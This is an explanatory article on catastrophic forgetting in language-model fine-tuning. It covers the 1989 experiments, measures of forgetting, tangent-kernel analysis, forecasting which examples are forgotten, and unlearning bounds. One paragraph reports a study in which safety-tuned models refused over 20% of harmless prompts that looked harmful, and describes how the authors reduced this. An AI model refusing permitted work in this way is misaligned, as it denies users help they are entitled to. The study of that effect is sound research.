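# Catastrophic forgetting during fine-tuning: how training on some data changes behaviour on the rest

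## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the severe loss of earlier abilities that can occur when a neural network is trained further on new data. For example, a language model given extra training on chemistry questions may get better at chemistry but worse at writing code. Researchers first drew attention to the effect around 1990, in small networks that learned sums and lists of paired items. It matters today because developers train language models in several successive rounds, and any round can damage abilities gained in earlier ones.

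### Training in outline

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. For one token, a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51.

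Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that brings the loss down:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the parameters, $L$ is the loss on the current batch of examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The loss covers only the current batch, but the same parameters also produce the model's outputs on every other input.

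Pretraining is the first and broadest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on something narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and gradient descent makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and usually makes low-scoring ones less probable.

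### Optimised data, retained data and spillover

The optimised data are the examples whose loss the current training step aims to change. The retained data are the examples on which behaviour should stay the same, whether or not they are used in training. For the chemistry model, the optimised data are the chemistry questions and the retained data are almost everything else. Nobody can list all the retained data, so researchers use samples.

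Spillover is the change that training on the optimised data causes in a model's outputs on retained data. It can improve those outputs. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. They found that the tuned models correctly answered many mathematics questions that the original models had got wrong. They attribute this to better use of information learned before tuning. Catastrophic forgetting is spillover that severely reduces performance on retained data, though there is no agreed threshold for how large the drop must be.

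Forgetting in this sense is unintended. In machine unlearning, a developer deliberately tries to remove the influence of certain training data, or a certain ability, so worse performance on that material is intended. Any damage to the model's other abilities is still unintended, and it arises in the same way as in ordinary fine-tuning.

A change that looks harmful may not be forgetting. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, pointed out that the field still has no unified definition of forgetting after decades of study, and that a learner who revises a belief on good evidence changes its outputs without forgetting anything. They define forgetting as the information a learner loses from its earlier state during an update, and prove that a learner following the exact rules of Bayesian probability never forgets in this sense, although new observations can change its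 predictions. Spillover is a cruder notion that counts any change in the outputs, so it is easier to measure but does not show whether a change did harm.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

McCloskey and Cohen ran the best-known early experiment in 1989, and French recounted it in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). They first trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two, and kept testing it on the first set. Within one to five learning trials on the second set, accuracy on the first had fallen from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the original sums right. Accuracy fell at the start of the second phase even on 1+2 and 2+1, which are in both sets.

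Some interference between old and new learning was expected, since people show it too. Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn the same syllables with new adjectives. Memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, and it recalled almost none of the first list after an amount of new training that left people still recalling about half. The network learned both lists without trouble when they were mixed in training. McCloskey and Cohen also tried adding units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes solved the problem.

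In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found much the same result in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognizing them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also often got worse at distinguishing studied items from new ones as learning went on, a flaw in a model of memory. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that started with some knowledge, but none fixed both problems.

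French traced catastrophic forgetting to the way these networks store everything in a single set of weights. Sharing weights is useful because what a network learns about one input carries over to similar inputs, but it also means that a change made for a new input disturbs old ones. The 1989 design was also a very harsh test, since the network was nearly blank and the first list was not repeated. French's review includes work by McRae and Hetherington, who pretrained a network on random samples from a domain with plenty of regular structure. Catastrophic interference then disappeared because new items resembled what the network already handled. A modern language model is closer to this pretrained network, and Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training pipelines.

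### The stability–plasticity dilemma

Any system that keeps learning must be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep the old. Stephen Grossberg named this the stability–plasticity dilemma. People can learn a new friend's face without fear of forgetting their parents' faces, as Grossberg wrote in *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (2000), but many learning algorithms don't guarantee that learning new material will preserve the old.

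Too much stability is also a failure. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes entrenchment, in which the items a network learns first become so fixed in its weights that it learns later items less well. The networks in the paper's simulations used a formula under which a unit's weights almost stop changing once its output is near 0 or 1. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the relevant term kept learning from stalling completely and removed the advantage of early items, which returned when the constant was zero.

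A measure of forgetting means little without a measure of how much the model learned during fine-tuning. A learning rate of zero prevents all forgetting but also all learning, and a very large one can wreck the model. To account for this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings and compared methods at equal performance on the new task.

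### Three measures of forgetting

Rise in loss is the most fine-grained of the usual measures because it gives a number for each retained example. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) describes a large table with a row for each new task and a column for each old training example. Each cell contains the rise in log perplexity, which is another name for the averaged loss defined above.

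A drop in task accuracy is closer to what users notice. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and counted any drop on six unrelated benchmarks as forgetting. The benchmarks covered areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Research on continual learning, where a model learns a sequence of tasks, has a standard formula for forgetting. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* gives it as the average, across earlier tasks, of the model's best past score minus its present score. If a model once scored 0.90 on one task and 0.80 on another, and now scores 0.60 and 0.70, its forgetting is the average of 0.30 and 0.10, or 0.20.

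The third measure compares the old model's outputs with the new model's and needs no correct answers at all. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original model with output probabilities $p$ and a fine-tuned model with output probabilities $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible outputs $y$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

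Suppose a retained question has two possible answers, and the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), which is 0.2301 − 0.1386, or 0.0915. The order of the models matters, and swapping them gives about 0.105. The logarithm in each term is how much higher the fine-tuned model's loss would be than the original's if $y$ were the right answer, so the KL divergence is the average rise in loss when the original model's own answers are treated as correct.

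The three measures can give different results on this one question. If "yes" is correct, the loss has risen by 0.29. Accuracy has not changed if the model always gives its most probable answer, which is still "yes", but if the model samples its answers from its probabilities, it will now be right 60% of the time instead of 80%. If "no" is correct, the KL divergence is the same 0.0915, even though the model has improved. KL divergence on retained data therefore measures the size of spillover but not whether it helped.

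Much recent work computes KL divergence on the optimised data instead. Shenfeld and colleagues did so because the set of earlier tasks is too vast to sample properly, and they found that it predicted drops in benchmark performance well. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. In some cases, a larger divergence did not come with more forgetting. It seems safest to treat divergence on the optimised data as a warning sign and to measure forgetting itself on retained data.

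### Level averages and changed answers

A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after fine-tuning, but it now misses ten that it used to get right and gets right ten that it used to miss. Harmon and colleagues object to averages for this reason, since knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count the two kinds of change separately, which here gives 10% forgetting and 10% backward transfer, their term for gains on old material.

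Some flips happen by chance. If the model either has learned an answer or picks at random among four options, its 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky right ones, so it had learned only 60. Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance by multiplying the lucky share, 10%, by the error rate after training, 30%. Subtracting these 3 points leaves 7 points of forgetting. That correction is probably too small, because the model is likely to guess again on the questions it guessed before. If it guesses on the same 40 questions both times, 7.5 of the 10 lucky answers will on average turn wrong without any forgetting.

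*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examines why losses and gains are nearly equal under quantisation, a compression method that stores a model's parameters at lower precision. Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, but models tend to prefer their right answers by a wide margin and their wrong answers by a narrow one, so a larger share of the wrong answers change. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. As a result, roughly as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Fine-tuning is not a random disturbance of this kind, but the same cancellation could also hide much of its spillover.

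### Lost outputs and lost knowledge

All of these measures look at outputs, and a model can stop producing an answer without losing the information behind it. In early work that French reviewed, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn its first list. They often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. Later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is so easily reversed.

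Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, separated the two kinds of loss in a setting where they knew exactly what there was to forget. They pretrained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, say, six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. The share of the other three in the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. The researchers then replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one and compared the model's internal activity before and after the replacement. The activity stayed almost identical, so the model still represented the two as equivalent. This changed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

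The loss depended on which retained data was used to measure it. It rose early and kept rising on sequences made up wholly of deleted expansions, but stayed close to the best achievable value for far longer on sequences where deleted expansions appeared only in the earlier context and the model had to predict a permitted continuation. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between behaviour and internal activity in a model they pretrained on text in two languages and fine-tuned on one. This gap is a hazard for unlearning, because a model that no longer displays an ability may still contain most of what it needs to display it again.

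## How one training step changes the outputs on other examples

A training step on one example changes a model's outputs on others because the same parameters produce them all. If the step is small, basic calculus gives the size and direction of each change.

### The first-order rule

Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a single number $f(x)$, and the target for that input is $y$. The error is $e = f(x) - y$, which is negative when the output is too low, and the squared loss is $\tfrac12 e^2$. The output gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast the output on $x$ changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $e\,\nabla f(x)$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

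$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, e \, \nabla f(x)$$

To find how far the output on another example $x'$ moves, multiply each parameter's change by the rate at which that parameter affects $f(x')$, then add up the results. This sum is an inner product, and it gives

$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta \, k(x', x)\, e, \qquad k(x',x) = \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

The quantity $k(x',x)$ is called the neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short. It is positive when parameter changes that raise the output on $x$ also raise the output on $x'$, and negative when they lower it. It is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, in which case a small training step on $x$ has almost no effect on the output on $x'$.

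For example, a linear model with two weights outputs the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The output gradient on any example is the example itself, so the rule is exact and the kernel is the inner product of the two examples. Suppose the optimised example is $x = (1, 0)$ with an error of −1, the retained example is $x' = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $\eta = 0.5$. The kernel between them is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. One step raises the first weight by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the output on $x$ rises by 0.5 and the output on $x'$ by 0.3. On a third example, (0, 1), the kernel is zero and the output does not change.

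Each further step on $x$ halves the remaining error. By convergence, the output on $x$ has risen by 1 and the output on $x'$ has risen by 0.6. If the model fitted $x'$ perfectly at the start, it now has an error of 0.6 there and a squared loss of ½ × 0.36 = 0.18. A lower learning rate would not reduce this damage, because the model would take more steps to reach the same weights. When a linear model trains on a single example, the output on $x'$ always moves $k(x',x)/k(x,x)$ times as far as the output on $x$.

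### Why the loss moves less than the outputs

After the first step in this example, the output on $x'$ has moved by 0.3, but its loss is only ½ × 0.09 = 0.045. Halving the learning rate would halve the movement to 0.15 and reduce the loss to a quarter, about 0.011. The output changes in proportion to the step size (a first-order effect), while the loss of a well-fitted example changes in proportion to the square of the step size (a second-order effect).

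To see why, write $L'$ for the loss on the retained example, $g'$ for the gradient of that loss, and $g$ for the gradient of the loss on the optimised example. A step of $-\eta g$ changes the retained loss by

$$\Delta L' \approx -\eta \, g' \cdot g + \tfrac12 \eta^2 \, g^\top H g$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the retained loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. If the model already fits the retained example, that example's loss is at its minimum, so $g'$ and the first term are zero and only the curvature term remains. In the linear example, $g$ is (−1, 0) and $g^\top H g$ is 0.36, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.045, as before.

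A language model rarely fits a single token perfectly, since most text could continue in several ways. The second-order result still holds for the average loss over possible continuations, weighted by the model's original probabilities. In the yes-or-no question from the previous section, moving the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6 gave a KL divergence of 0.0915. Moving it half as far, to 0.7, gives 0.0257, less than a third as much. With this smaller move, the loss on "yes" rises by 0.13 and the loss on "no" falls by 0.41, but "yes" counts four times as much in the average, so the two changes nearly cancel. The average loss on a large body of retained text can therefore stay almost flat while the losses on individual passages rise or fall considerably.

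### When spillover helps and when it harms

If the model has an error $e'$ on the retained example, the training step changes the loss on that example by $-\eta \, k(x',x)\, e\, e'$ to first order. When the kernel is positive, this loss falls if the two errors have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. Equivalently, training on one example reduces the loss on another, to first order, when their loss gradients have a positive inner product.

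In the linear example, one step on $x$ raises the output on $x'$ by 0.3 whatever the target for $x'$ is. The effect on the loss depends on the error there beforehand:

| Error on $x'$ before | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (output much too low) | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| −0.1 (output slightly too low) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0 (perfect fit) | 0 | 0.045 |
| +1 (output much too high) | 0.5 | 0.845 |

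A training step lowers the loss on another example only if it moves that example's output in the right direction by less than twice the error. An output that is only slightly too low can therefore be raised so far that its loss increases. An example the model already fits perfectly can only get worse. This is one reason to expect gains mostly on material the model handled badly before, such as the mathematics questions on which Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning had improved performance.

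Safety training can produce intended and unintended spillover at once. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As intended, the models learned to refuse harmful prompts in general, and the two larger ones rejected more than 90%. But all three also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu and colleagues estimated the tangent kernel between small groups of prompts and found that it was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes throughout training. When the kernel is high in this way, training that makes refusal more likely on one group also makes it more likely on the other. Adding an earlier training stage that pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two groups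 reduced unnecessary refusals while preserving most of the safety gain. This result makes it more likely that the overlap between the groups was a cause of the unnecessary refusals.

### The three-factor form for language models

A language model has many outputs. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adapted the first-order rule to this setting. For a step on input $x$ with correct token $y$, the changes in the log probabilities of all tokens on another input $x'$ are

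$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x',x) \, \mathcal{G}(x,y) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution and $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. From right to left, the factors work as follows.

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction on $x$ and the training target. It equals the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. It is large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero once the model has learned the example.

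Here the tangent kernel $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens. It turns the gap on $x$ into changes in the logits on $x'$.

$\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the changes matter. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on $x'$, from each logit's change.

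Suppose there are only three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on $x$, and the first is correct. The gap is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Let $\eta$ be 0.5, and let $\mathcal{K}$ have 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The kernel has this form when training changes only the model's output layer. The logits on $x'$ then change by 0.24, −0.15 and −0.09. If the probabilities on $x'$ were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the weighted average change is −0.105, and subtracting it gives changes in log probability of 0.345, −0.045 and 0.015. The third token becomes slightly more probable even though its logit fell, because the logit of the dominant second token fell further. To first order, the new probabilities are 0.135, 0.764 and 0.102. The exact values are 0.140, 0.759 and 0.101.

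When a model trains on a whole response, each token acts as a separate training example whose input is the prompt plus the tokens before it, and the effects add up. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. Training on the answer to question B can also make the model more likely to use phrases and facts from that answer when it responds to question A.

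Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrated the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One large step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" on an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on an image of a 0. Ren also tracked the size of the kernel over 1,000 passes through the data. The size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after a messy first 30 passes or so. Effects in the same direction could therefore accumulate over many steps. These effects faded as the network approached convergence.

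A large kernel means that two examples interact strongly, but forgetting also depends on the direction of the effect. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught two models that handle both images and text to solve jigsaw puzzles. They estimated a lower bound on the size of the kernel between the puzzle data and an older task, locating objects in images. Training data that contained only answers had a much larger bound than data that also contained reasoning, and it caused more forgetting. In the smaller model, accuracy on one object-locating benchmark fell from 88.8% to 6.1% after training on answers alone, and to 74.2% after training on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Part of the drop to 6.1% came from a change of format, because the model often replied with a list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of the labelled coordinates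 the benchmark expected. But in the same model, GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting than reasoning produced by a version of the model itself, even though the kernel bound was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning.

### Why real gradients overlap

If gradients pointed in random directions, there would be almost no spillover in a large model. The inner product of two random unit vectors in $p$ dimensions is a sum of $p$ terms, each typically about $1/p$ in size and as likely to be positive as negative. Such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so its size is typically about $\sqrt{p} \times 1/p = 1/\sqrt{p}$. For a model with a billion parameters, that is about 0.00003.

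Real gradients are far from random because they pass through the same layers. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is the outer product of the activity entering the layer and the error signal coming back from the layers above. The inner product between two examples' gradients is therefore the inner product of their activity vectors times the inner product of their error signals. These vectors usually have thousands of entries rather than billions, and similar words, grammar and formats make them resemble one another. If both pairs had an overlap of only 0.3 after scaling to length 1, the gradients would overlap by 0.09, nearly 3,000 times the figure for random gradients.

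This overlap often doesn't match human ideas of similarity, although it does for 4s and 9s. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) measured how fine-tuning on a single sample changed a model's other outputs, and checked whether the changes had properties one would want, such as an influence that weakens as meanings grow further apart. Both simple image networks and a modern language model violated these properties.

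### Forecasting which examples a model will forget

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) trained language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters to correct a single wrong answer, then checked which of the models' previously correct answers on 36 older tasks had become wrong. Between 1% and 10% had, depending on the setup.

Correcting a model's answer on one example can change its answer on a seemingly unrelated one. In one case, correcting a FLAN-T5 model's answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods from "Media Release" to "Behavior study" caused it to label two questions about losing weight quickly "not duplicates". It had correctly labelled them "duplicates" before. On the research question, the correction lowered the logit of "not" by 3.38 and that of "duplicates" by 3.78, which did no harm because neither word was a plausible answer there. On the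 weight-loss pair, the same logits fell by roughly a tenth as much, 0.26 and 0.40. "Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so its larger drop put "not" ahead by 0.07.

Jin and Ren then tried to predict which answers the model would forget. They scored each method by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only if the method identifies most of the forgotten examples with few false alarms. The simplest method flagged old examples that the model had often forgotten after earlier corrections, regardless of the new example. The second used the first-order rule with a fixed kernel, computed from the model's final-layer representations. For the third, they trained a separate model to predict which pairs of examples would interfere.

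| Model and trained parameters | Past frequency | Fixed kernel | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer only | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all parameters | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer only | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all parameters | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer only | 63.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
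| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The fixed kernel did well in two of the three cases where only the output layer changed, which is where it equals the true tangent kernel. It failed badly everywhere else, but a kernel built from the final layer misses all the overlap in the layers below, so those failures don't refute the first-order rule. Jin and Ren did not compute the full kernel, which would have needed a separate backward pass through the network for every vocabulary token at every output position.

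They later studied whole fine-tuning runs in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, using the table of new tasks against old training examples described in the previous section. For the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the table covered 85 tasks and about 140,000 passages of pretraining text.

The simplest model of the tables gives each task one number for how destructive it is and each passage one number for how fragile it is, then multiplies the two to estimate the forgetting. This rank-1 model explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo tables, and a sum of three such products explained at least 69%. With a smaller set of 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2. Some of the remaining structure depended on the particular task. For example, OLMo-7B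 forgot passages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when it learned summarisation and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

This regularity makes it possible to predict forgetting from a few measurements. After fine-tuning a model on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on just 30 old examples and predicted the rest of that task's row from the patterns in other rows, much as a film service predicts ratings. For the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B, this predicted which answers would become wrong with an F1 of 58.2, against 6.4 for random guessing. On kinds of task that the table had not covered, the F1 fell to 42.9. A simpler method, which adds a number for the task to a number for the example, scored 55.8 on familiar kinds of task and 43.6 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the predictable forgetting therefore seems to come from some examples being easier to forget and some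 tasks causing more forgetting overall, and relatively little from how particular tasks affect particular examples.

### Where the linear picture breaks

The first-order rule describes one small step of plain gradient descent, and real fine-tuning departs from that in at least three ways.

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, during which the errors and the kernel change. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that the overall size of the kernel held fairly steady during fine-tuning, but the individual entries could still change. On OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren compared actual forgetting after 1,000 steps with the inner products of the gradients at the start, and found a correlation of only 0.06. They also tried the inner product of each passage's starting gradient with the actual change in weights. That correlation was about zero (−0.003), so an unexpected training path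 can't be the only reason the predictions failed. The curvature term is a plausible cause, since pretraining has already lowered the loss on these passages and left little first-order effect. Noise is another, because Jin and Ren compressed the gradients by random projection to save storage, which could obscure small inner products.

Large steps alone can make the rule inaccurate. If the learning rate is ten times higher, the predicted change is ten times larger, but the leading terms the rule leaves out are a hundred times larger.

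Most language models also train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. This can greatly increase spillover. Suppose the linear model trains on $x = (1, 0.1)$ with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5. Plain gradient descent raises the weights by 0.5 and 0.05, so the output on (0, 1) rises by 0.05. Adam's first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Both weights rise by 0.5, so the output on (0, 1) also rises by 0.5, ten times as much as with plain gradient descent. On later steps, Adam also carries over momentum from earlier batches, so the change in outputs depends on those batches as well as the current example.

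These departures matter less when something keeps the parameters near their starting point. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* develops a linear theory of fine-tuning with an explicit penalty for moving away from that point. The theory assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, but in experiments with LoRA its conclusions also held for the usual language-model loss and for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It is still unknown whether they extend to ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty.

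## Why spillover is usually small when the retained set is large

When a model trains on a large mixture of data, adding or removing a few examples usually changes its average behaviour on the rest very little, even though gradients in real networks overlap and each new example could disturb thousands of old ones. Three short derivations help explain why. They rest on different assumptions, but all three include the retained data in the training objective, which most fine-tuning does not.

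### Balance at a joint minimum

Suppose a model trains on $n_f$ optimised examples and $n_r$ retained examples together until it reaches a minimum of the total loss. Write $g_f$ for the gradient of the average loss on the optimised examples and $g_r$ for the gradient of the average loss on the retained ones. The gradient of the total loss is zero at a minimum, so

$$n_f\, g_f + n_r\, g_r = 0, \qquad g_r = -\frac{n_f}{n_r}\, g_f$$

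To first order, a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ changes the average optimised loss by $g_f \cdot \Delta\theta$ and the average retained loss by $g_r \cdot \Delta\theta$, and the second change is $-n_f/n_r$ times the first. With 100 optimised and 9,900 retained examples, this ratio is −1/99, so a step that lowers the average optimised loss by 0.1 raises the average retained loss by about 0.001. The total decrease and the total increase are both 10, but the increase is spread over 99 times as many examples.

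This ratio is how much the retained loss rises per unit of further reduction in the fine-tuning loss, at the point where joint training stops. If a model starts at a minimum of the retained loss alone, its first fine-tuning steps barely raise that loss, because the gradient $g_r$ is zero there.

The derivation assumes a small step, a true minimum and a loss with no penalty terms. A cruder bound holds for steps of any size and for any model, however nonlinear. If joint training leaves the total loss no higher than it started, the total rise on the retained examples can't exceed the total fall on the optimised ones. A language model's loss can't go below zero, so an average optimised loss that starts at 2 can fall by at most 2. With 99 retained examples for every optimised one, the average retained loss can then rise by at most 2/99, or about 0.02. If the objective includes a penalty on large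 weights, the total retained loss can rise further, by up to the amount the penalty falls.

The sizes of the two sets matter here only because every example has equal weight in the total. If a developer fills half of each batch with optimised examples and half with retained ones, the two averages count equally and the ratio becomes 1, however large the retained set is.

### Stability when the data change

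A second argument limits how far removing $m$ of the $n$ training examples can move the best-fitting parameters. It requires that no example's loss gradient be longer than some constant $G$, and that the average loss on the remaining examples be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) proves that such a loss, at a distance $D$ from its minimum, exceeds its lowest value by at least $\tfrac12\mu D^2$. Its gradient there has a length of at least $\mu D$.

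Start at the minimum for all $n$ examples. The gradients sum to zero there, so the gradients of the remaining examples add up to minus the gradients of the $m$ removed ones. That sum has a length of at most $mG$, and dividing by $n-m$ gives the largest possible gradient of the remaining average loss. Since a gradient of that length can occur only within a limited distance of the new minimum,

$$D \le \frac{G}{\mu} \cdot \frac{m}{n-m}$$

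When $m$ is small, the shift is of order $m/n$. If $G$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.1, removing 100 examples out of 10,000 moves the parameters by at most 0.101, and removing 100 out of 100,000 by at most about 0.01. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) treats this kind of stability bound as standard.

Adding the same $m$ examples moves the parameters back over the same distance, so the bound covers learning as well as unlearning. Before learning, a model fitted to the retained examples is at the minimum of their average loss, so moving a distance $D$ away raises that loss roughly in proportion to $D^2$. With ten times as many retained examples, the worst-case rise in their average loss is about a hundredth as large, and the total rise is about a tenth as large.

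The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, but it did appear in early guarantees for complete unlearning procedures. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that the number of examples a procedure can delete while keeping the model useful can be independent of the number of parameters. In the best earlier guarantee, from Sekhari and colleagues in 2021, the number of deletable examples fell with the fourth root of the number of parameters, so it halved for a model with 16 times as many parameters.

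Deep networks do not meet the strong convexity assumption, because their loss has many separate minima and hardly changes in some directions. Weight decay, a common penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, adds a little curvature everywhere, but usually too little to give a useful bound. With a penalty strength of 0.0005, $G$ equal to 1, and 100 examples removed out of 10,000, the bound on the shift is about 20, which would be uninformative for most models even if the rest of the loss were convex.

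### The exact shift in a linear model

For linear models there is an exact answer. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, considered a linear model trained with squared loss and a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$. Let the rows of $X_f$ be the inputs to remove, let $X_r$ contain the inputs to keep, and let $e_f$ be the original model's errors on the removed examples. Retraining from scratch without those examples changes the outputs on any set of inputs $X_a$ by

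$$\Delta f(X_a) = \frac1n\, X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top e_f, \qquad H_r = \frac1n X_r^\top X_r + \lambda I$$

From right to left, $X_f^\top$ turns the errors into a gradient, $H_r^{-1}$ turns the gradient into a parameter change, and $X_a$ turns the parameter change into a change in the outputs. Without $H_r^{-1}$, the matrix product would be $X_a X_f^\top$, which is the tangent kernel. The inverse curvature $H_r^{-1}$ shrinks the parameter change in directions that strongly affect the retained outputs.

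Zhao and colleagues name two cases of the matrix $X_a H_r^{-1} X_f^\top$. When $X_a$ is the forget set, they call it forget self-leverage, which measures how distinctive the removed examples are given the rest of the data. When $X_a$ is the retain set, it is retain cross-leverage, which measures how strongly the change carries over to retained outputs. They extend the analysis to neural networks with a local approximation.

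By the same formula, a large retained set doesn't limit movement in directions that no retained example uses; only the weight penalty does. Such movement can't affect the retained examples, but it can still change behaviour on other inputs that the developer cares about but did not include.

### Leverage in least squares

The third argument gives typical sizes rather than upper limits. Take ordinary least squares with $p$ parameters and $n$ examples, where $n$ is larger than $p$, the inputs vary in all $p$ directions and there is no penalty. The fitted outputs are a fixed linear function of the targets:

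$$\hat y = P y, \qquad P = X (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top$$

The entry $P_{ij}$ is the change in the fitted output on example $i$ when the target for example $j$ rises by 1. The diagonal entry $P_{jj}$, called the leverage of example $j$, is the change in that example's own fitted output. The diagonal entries add up to $p$, so the average leverage is $p/n$.

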